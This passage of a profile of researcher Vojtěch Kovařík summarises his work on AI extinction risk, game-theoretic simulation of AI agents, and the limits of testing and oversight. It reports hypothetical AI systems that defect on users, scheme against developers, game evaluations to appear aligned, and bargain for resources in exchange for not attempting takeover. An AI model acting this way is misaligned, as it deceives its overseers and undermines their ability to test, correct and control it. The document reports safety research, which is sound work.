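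Each condition seems to make a model harder to analyse. An AI that can take apart its surroundings, copy itself and tamper with its own restrictions has far more strategies than a poker player, and nobody can list them in advance. If every model that meets the conditions is too complex to solve, theory cannot settle the question. Experiments might settle it only by creating the danger. Kovařík and colleagues therefore suggest that, if the risk exists, current scientific methods may be unable to detect it.

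Kovařík and colleagues reach this conclusion from the conditions by judgement. They use a series of examples to show that none of the conditions is redundant, but they do not prove that a model meeting them all must be intractable. They also leave open the possibility of splitting the question into independent parts, each with its own manageable model.

In the forum post that introduced the paper, Kovařík concludes that even if the law were true, researchers in AI and computer science would probably not have found evidence of the risk with their usual methods. *Formalising Catastrophic Goodhart*, his series of posts around the paper, raises the possibility that these fields have a fundamental blind spot. This does not show that the risk is real, and in a later discussion he said only that people should not count the lack of a test as evidence against it.

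He also credited Conitzer with an example of a world in which one could refute the law. In that world, people have already settled so far away that nothing from Earth could ever reach them, so a short argument from physics would show that no AI built on Earth could kill everyone.

The main objection in the post's comments was to the word "extinction". One commenter found literal extinction an odd outcome to study because it depends on questions that are very hard to reason about, such as whether aliens would pay an AI to preserve human minds, and suggested a term for catastrophes that kill more than a billion people. Kovařík replied that humanity could suffer such a catastrophe and still regain control of its future, whereas he wanted to study cases in which a misaligned system takes over completely. He added that the choice of outcome made little difference to the paper, which is about what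 a model needs, not whether the argument succeeds.

Another commenter used the paper's own method to argue that its list of conditions was incomplete. If "extinction" is meant literally, a model must also represent the AI's strategic reasons for sparing people, such as an offer from a rival AI it expects to meet one day. Without them, the commenter wrote, the model is as useless as one with a stationary Moon. The criticism is fair, but it strengthens the paper's conclusion, since another condition would make a suitable model even more complex.

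### A plan he does not think is good

Three weeks before he posted the extinction paper, Kovařík (2024) used *My Alignment "Plan"* to describe the plan that his own actions seemed to follow. He did not think it was a good plan, but he had no better one and suspected that many other researchers were following it without saying so.

The plan depends on avoiding a "sharp left turn", a sudden and extreme growth in an AI system's capabilities that might leave it far more powerful than anything around it. Kovařík thought every current approach to alignment would fail if this happened. He put the chance of it happening soon enough to matter at between 5 and 95 per cent, depending on the day, and on most days above 50.

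One option is to hope that the turn never comes. Otherwise, the first step is to convince everyone not to build systems that could undergo it, with the help of research that makes the danger clear to politicians and the public. The second is to use AI only to automate processes that people already trust. For example, a calculator automates long multiplication, which people understand and know is harmless. This would rule out reinforcement learning, in which a system searches for actions that score well, because nobody has checked all the actions it might find. Kovařík admits that the boundary is vague, since one could call a neural network safe on the grounds that it only multiplies matrices.

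The third step is to solve the problems that an automated economy would bring. He argues that competition now gives companies some reason to treat people well, since a firm that pays less than its workers can live on will lose out to one that pays more. Once machines do most of the work, a company could succeed without benefiting anyone, and people could gradually lose control of their future even if no single system seized power.

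One commenter wrote that Walmart pays so little that many of its employees depend on welfare, so the economy is already far from aligned and the work of aligning it should not wait for AI. The example goes directly against Kovařík's claim about wages. It suggests that competition offers less protection than he assumed, but it does not refute his prediction that automation would weaken whatever protection remains. The comments also included proposals for independent audits, sandboxed testing and international treaties, which Kovařík thought were worth having but only loosely related to his first two steps.

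### How decent people can make a reckless company

In October 2025 Kovařík turned to the companies that build AI. *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* (Kovařík, 2025) starts from the observation that, financially, a company loses no more if the world ends than if it goes bankrupt. Suppose a company must choose between a 10 per cent chance of destroying the world and a certain loss of 20 per cent of its market share. If it counts only its own losses, the first option costs it 10 per cent of its business on average and the second costs it 20 per cent, so it should choose the first.

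Kovařík argues that a company could make this choice even if every employee opposed it. People's estimates of the danger differ, so a company that hires only those with low estimates ends up with staff who sincerely believe the risky option is fine. If it replaces anyone who objects, each employee can reason that objecting alone would achieve nothing. It can also divide the facts that reveal the danger among teams that rarely talk. Companies need not plan any of this, because competition favours those that happen to work this way. He is sure such mechanisms play some role in real AI companies but does not claim to know how much they matter.

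A commenter who worked at OpenAI confirmed part of this account. The commenter wrote that selective hiring was "very real" because many people who worried about extinction refused to join, and others left under stress or because they felt sidelined. The commenter thought secrecy between teams mattered less, since teams in any large company talk too little, and estimated that most staff did not take the risk of extinction seriously. That fits Kovařík's point about hiring, but it suggests that fewer employees fit his case of people who see the danger and cannot stop it.

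The main disagreement was about motive. Another commenter argued that many employees knowingly accept the risk because they think a less responsible company would gain power if theirs failed. On this view, the employees agree with the company's decision, so there may be no conflict to explain. The commenter was unsure how wrong this reasoning is, but found it worrying that people at so many rival companies apply it to their own company.

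In the same discussion, Kovařík noted that hiring bias might be hidden behind something as vague as "culture fit". He also warned against using this kind of explanation too freely, since anyone whose theory failed a test could always claim that the real mechanism was more indirect.

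## What did he do at Carnegie Mellon, and what has he done since?

At CMU, Kovařík studied simulation games, in which one player may pay to run a copy of the other and see its choice before acting. This is rarely possible with people, but anyone who has an AI system's code can run it in advance. This research led to his later work on AI evaluation, the testing of AI systems to learn what they can do or how they will behave.

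The topic suited FOCAL, which aims to develop a game theory for advanced AI agents, with a focus on cooperation. In the Future of Life Institute's profile *Vincent Conitzer*, Conitzer warns that AI systems that stubbornly pursue their own objectives could all end up far worse off than if they had cooperated. He thinks there may be new ways to avoid such outcomes, because designers can make AI agents fundamentally unlike human players. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Expert in Ethics and AI Joins CMU Faculty This Fall*, the Center for Emerging Risk Research in Basel gave $3 million for the lab and the Cooperative AI Foundation in London gave $500,000. The foundation announced its grant, its first major one, along with an open call for postdocs.

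Kovařík's postdoc at FOCAL probably ran from late 2022 or early 2023 until about the summer of 2024. Conitzer was due to arrive at CMU in autumn 2022, and Kovařík's first paper on simulation, from 2023, lists only FOCAL as his affiliation. A paper from October 2024 lists both CMU and CTU, and one from August 2025 lists only CTU. The Czech Science Foundation funded him from September to December 2024.

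### Checking an AI before trusting it

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) starts from a game about trust. Caspar Oesterheld was then a doctoral student at CMU and, according to the MATS page *Caspar Oesterheld*, served as FOCAL's assistant director.

Alice has $100,000 in savings that earn no interest. A company called Bobble offers her an AI assistant to manage the money. If the AI cooperates, it makes a profit of $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split evenly. But Bobble may have instructed it to defect and take both the savings and the profit. For $7,000, Alice can hire a programmer to simulate the AI and find out whether it will cooperate. She then trusts it if it will and walks out if it won't. The payoffs below are in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

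| Alice's choice | The AI cooperates | The AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| Walk out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Trust blindly | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Simulate, then decide | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

Without simulation, Alice gains from trusting Bobble only if Bobble defects less than one time in five. But if Alice trusts, Bobble earns more by defecting, so she walks out in every Nash equilibrium and both get nothing.

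For Alice and Bobble to do business in equilibrium, both must randomise. If Alice always simulated, Bobble would always cooperate. Alice could then save $7,000 by skipping the simulation, but if she skipped it, Bobble would gain by defecting.

Suppose the AI, Bobble, defects with probability d. Simulating Bobble saves Alice 100 if it would defect and nothing otherwise, so simulating is worth 100d on average, and it costs 7. If it were worth more than 7, she would never trust blindly, and if it were worth less, she would never simulate. She is willing to do either only if 100d = 7, so Bobble defects 7 per cent of the time.

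Bobble earns $25,000 for certain by cooperating. Defecting earns $150,000, but only when Alice trusts blindly. The two options earn the same on average if Alice trusts blindly one sixth of the time (25/150), so she simulates the other five sixths. On average, Alice earns 0.93 × $25,000 − $7,000 = $16,250, and Bobble earns $25,000.

If the cost of simulating changes to c, the same calculation gives d = c/100. Alice's probabilities stay the same, because they depend only on Bobble's payoffs. Cheaper simulation therefore makes Bobble defect less often without making Alice simulate more often. At a cost of $2,000, Bobble defects 2 per cent of the time and Alice earns $22,500. At $20,000, she no longer gains anything.

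Simulation makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, because the old equilibrium, in which Alice walks out, also remains. If simulation costs $7,000 and Bobble defects at least 72 per cent of the time, it cooperates too rarely for simulation to be worth the cost. Alice then walks out, and Bobble has no reason to change because it gets nothing whatever it does.

### When simulation helps and when it does harm

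Kovařík and colleagues prove that the good result extends to all games in which trust is the only obstacle, meaning that both players would do better than in any equilibrium if the simulated player could commit to an action in advance. In these games, if simulation is cheap enough and a technical condition on ties holds, there is an equilibrium with simulation that is better for both players than any equilibrium without it.

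In a zero-sum game such as matching pennies, only the simulator can benefit. In other games, simulation can hurt the simulator even when it is free and voluntary. In one example, the simulated player normally chooses left, and the simulator's best reply earns the simulator 2 and the simulated player 1. If the simulated player expects to be observed, it can choose right instead, and the simulator's best reply then earns the simulator 1 and the simulated player 2.

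Simulation can also hurt both players. Suppose two partners can start a business worth 100 to each, and one of them then protects the profits with a random four-letter password. The other won't risk jail by guessing it. But if the other can cheaply simulate the choice of password, they can steal the money, so the first partner refuses to start the business. Both would prefer simulation to be too expensive to use. In some games, an intermediate cost is best.

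No simple rule separates the games where simulation helps from those where it harms. Kovařík and colleagues prove that it is co-NP-hard to decide whether simulation adds an equilibrium at least as good for both players as every existing one, so no known method can answer the question for all large games in a reasonable time. But if the payoffs contain no special coincidences and simulating lowers a player's payoff only slightly, a computer can find all the equilibria in time proportional to the size of the payoff table.

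### When the AI can toss a coin

The 2023 paper assumes that simulation reveals exactly what the AI will do, even if it chooses at random. This may be unrealistic, since an AI might use a source of randomness that nobody else can predict. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) therefore lets the simulator see only the probabilities of the AI's choices. Kovařík wrote it with Nathaniel Sauerberg, Lewis Hammond and Conitzer, and it appeared at the AAMAS conference in 2025.

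In their version of the trust game, Bob sends a robot to deal with Alice. If she trusts it and it cooperates, both earn 20. If it defects, she loses 100 and Bob gains 100. Simulation costs 2.

Suppose Bob's robot always cooperates. He could replace it with one that cooperates 99 per cent of the time, and Alice would still trust it after simulating it. He can keep lowering the figure until trusting earns her nothing on average, which happens at 100/120, or about 83 per cent. Alice has already paid for the simulation when she decides whether to trust the robot, so the cost doesn't affect that decision. But this robot leaves her no profit to cover the cost, so she has no reason to simulate it. The only equilibrium is again the one in which she walks out.

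Kovařík and colleagues prove a similar result for every game in which the simulated player sees the simulator's move before acting. In these games, simulation adds no equilibrium that is better for both players, provided the simulated player never chooses a response when another would be better for both.

The result changes if Alice can trust the robot partially. Suppose she can limit her exposure so that cooperation earns each side only 10 and defection moves only 25 from her to Bob. The robot cannot tell how far she trusts it. If it cooperates less than about 88 per cent of the time, she prefers partial trust, which earns Bob much less, so he sends a robot that cooperates at about that rate. Fully trusting this robot earns Alice about 5.9 on average, more than the simulation costs. In the equilibrium, Bob mostly sends this robot, but 8 per cent of the time he sends one that always defects.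 Alice sometimes simulates the robot and otherwise trusts it partially, and both make a profit.

Simulation can also help when the players have to agree on a joint project before the question of trust arises. When cooperation depends on privacy, seeing only the probabilities can be better for both players than seeing everything. In the password example, the other partner would learn only that the password was random, so the money would stay safe. Deciding whether simulation helps in a given game remains computationally hard in general.

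### From simulation to AI testing

Simulating an AI before dealing with it is an idealised form of testing. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) applies the same kind of analysis to the tests that developers run before releasing a system. Kovařík wrote this position paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, with Conitzer and three researchers at Oxford, Sami Petersen, Eric Olav Chen and Alexis Ghersengorin.

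They argue that tests will stay informative only if their designers allow for AI systems that understand their situation and reason strategically. An AI need not be conscious or have real desires, as long as it behaves as if it were reasoning this way. They also argue that game theory can help check safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is unlikely to cause unacceptable harm.

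One of their examples shows how writing an argument down formally can expose a hidden assumption. A company has a coding assistant that is equally likely to be aligned or to be misaligned, with goals its developers did not want. If a misaligned assistant would write insecure code in 1 per cent of tasks, and this one passes 1,000 tests, the chance that it is misaligned falls below 1 in 20,000. The arithmetic is correct, but it relies on the assumption that the AI's behaviour is fixed, whatever the AI knows or wants. If the AI is strategic, passing the tests may be much weaker evidence. Kovařík and colleagues also warn against trusting their own simple models too far, because a result about a model may not hold in reality.

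Some critics would wait for stronger evidence that AI systems scheme against their developers. Kovařík and colleagues reply that people might not notice scheming straight away and that solutions could take time to develop. Others expect reliable testing to be easy, perhaps because researchers will be able to read deception from a system's internal workings. Kovařík and colleagues answer that this is speculation about how future methods will perform on future systems.

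The most serious objection to their programme is that testing will fail altogether for superintelligent AI, so work on improving it creates a false sense of safety. They say in a footnote that Kovařík is sympathetic to this view. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) take a similar position in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, arguing that tests can show that a system has at least a certain ability but cannot set an upper limit on what it can do, and that the current paradigm cannot overcome such limitations. Kovařík and colleagues consider the evidence that testing will eventually fail far from conclusive, and call for research to settle the question. Their reply justifies more research, but it doesn't justify relying on tests in the meantime.

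### Evaluation as one tool among many

Kovařík reconsidered the simulation papers in *Evaluation as a (Cooperation-Enabling?) Tool* (December 2025). He thought they gave a fairly bleak picture because they studied evaluation on its own. In practice, people also have contracts, reputations, penalties and repeated dealings. He therefore proposed judging evaluation by how much it reduces the total effort and resources needed to reach a good outcome.

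His example is a package that Alice wants Bob's robot to deliver. Without evaluation, Bob could promise not to steal it, but he would have to resist a temptation worth 900 to keep his promise. Alice could threaten revenge instead, but carrying out the threat would risk jail, which she counts as a loss of 100,000. With evaluation, she only needs to commit to a $100 check of the robot's code, for instance by paying the programmer in advance and showing Bob the receipt. Bob's best choice is then to send a cooperative robot every time.

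The same commitment would help Alice in the 2023 game. If she could bind herself to simulate Bobble every time, it would always cooperate, and she would earn $18,000 instead of $16,250. If the AI can randomise unpredictably, Alice must also commit to rejecting it if it cooperates less often than she demands. Kovařík therefore stresses committing both to do the evaluation properly and to act on its results.

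He also qualifies the finding that easy simulation can hurt both players, since a developer who stood to lose from it would make the AI harder to simulate. He sums up the second paper by saying that unpredictable randomness makes evaluation useless without additional tools. This is harsher than the paper's conclusion, unless partial trust counts as such a tool.

The title comes from Kovařík's conjecture that once AI systems are strategic and know about evaluation, evaluating them will often help people only if it also benefits at least some of the systems. Many evaluations of people already work because the person benefits, as in a job interview. The title has a question mark because, he says, one can find counterexamples. He also predicts that AI will be much harder to evaluate than people, possibly so hard that evaluation stops working.

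*Eval Cooperativeness Mitigates Evaluation Gaming in LLMs* (2026) takes a different approach to cooperation, training language models on invented documents about cooperating with evaluators. In some tests, this closed 70 to 100 per cent of the gap between the models' behaviour under evaluation and in use. The result suggests that training can make current models more cooperative, but the experiment does not test Kovařík's conjecture about what strategic systems would choose in their own interest.

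### Back in Prague

Kovařík, now at both CTU and Charles University, runs Understanding the Limitations of AI Oversight with Tomáš Gavenčiak, a computer scientist who has helped organise the Human-Aligned AI Summer School. They use "oversight" to mean any method that relies on observing an AI, including tests, monitoring, gradual release and most attempts to interpret its internal workings. They argue that passing tests does not by itself show how a capable, strategic AI will behave in use.

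The project aims to make existing oversight more effective, and to establish where it does not work so that people become more willing to invest in alternatives. Effective Ventures funds the project. Kovařík also has funding from CTU, and the Long-Term Future Fund supported him in 2025. Since June 2026, he and Gavenčiak have published their ideas in a series of posts, *AI oversight and its limitations*, as starting points for experiments and formal work.

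In July 2026, they proposed the Human Substitution Test, which involves considering whether an evaluation would still work if a competent person with their own agenda, who knew they might be evaluated, took the AI's place. A translation test usually would, since a translator wants to show their skill. But employers use cameras, audits and rules that require two signatures to guard against theft, rather than relying on an exam to find out whether someone will steal. Similarly, countries rely on constitutions, term limits and independent oversight instead of testing politicians to see whether they can be trusted with power.

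Kovařík and Gavenčiak conclude that the most important safety questions about AI resemble those for which tests of people are least reliable. They do not claim that AI systems behave like people. The comparison gives only a minimum difficulty for evaluating AI, since a more capable AI could be harder to evaluate than a person. AI is easier to study in some ways, though, because researchers can inspect its internal workings and repeat a test after resetting its memory. An earlier draft was titled *The Human Substitution Test as a Terminal Diagnosis for AI Evaluations*. The published title uses "sanity check" instead, which suits an argument by analogy better.

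One reader objected that people do rely on judgements of honesty. A supervisor may stop checking a student's work closely after years of working together, and parents hire babysitters with a good reputation. The reply was that a track record does count, but that there is no honesty exam comparable to a driving test. The authors also found a weakness in their own argument, which is that a test could be useful even if nobody currently uses it on people. They suspect, for example, that testing political candidates for basic numeracy and certain personality traits would improve politics, even though people would try to game the tests.

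They also differ on what to do instead. Kovařík would prefer to slow AI progress until alignment is solved, or to automate only processes that people already trust, as in his 2024 plan. Gavenčiak has more hope for institutional safeguards, provided they form a coherent system.

### Making deals with misaligned AI

On 7 August 2026, Kovařík published an agenda for trading with partially misaligned AIs, the newest post on his VojtaKovarik profile as of September. He argues that most misaligned systems would share some human goals or at least have something to gain from a deal. Developers currently respond to misalignment by retraining a system or shutting it down, so it has little reason to reveal its goals.

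His simplest example is a chatbot that likes swearing. Its developers might let it write rude blog posts for people who choose to read them, in return for its cooperation with their safety measures. In a more serious case, an AI believes that if it tried to take over the world, it would have a 20 per cent chance of succeeding and a further 10 per cent chance of destroying the world. It offers not to try in return for a quarter of future resources. Kovařík calls these scenarios hopelessly unrealistic today, and uses them to ask what would have to exist before such deals could work.

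Either side may have to reveal secrets to show how strong its position is, so he suggests that each could appoint an AI delegate to negotiate in a secure environment. Only the agreement would leave that environment, and both delegates' memories would then be wiped. Developers could make promises credible by building a record of keeping smaller ones, signing binding contracts or placing resources in trust. An independent organisation could represent an AI whose preferences are unclear.

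Better safety methods would also make deals cheaper, because an AI with little chance of succeeding on its own should accept less. This would give companies a financial reason to invest in safety. But a policy of paying misaligned systems could reward misalignment or encourage threats, and no company can make promises on behalf of humanity. Kovařík leaves these problems to future research.

Others have made similar proposals. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes that an AI help make future systems safe and that its developers donate in return to a foundation that serves the AI's interests. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* treats the value of a deal as roughly the product of what each side gains and how credible each side's offer is, so a generous offer can make up for weak credibility, but no offer is large enough if the AI does not believe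 it at all. Kovařík's proposals on trust therefore matter more to the agenda than the exact terms of any bargain.
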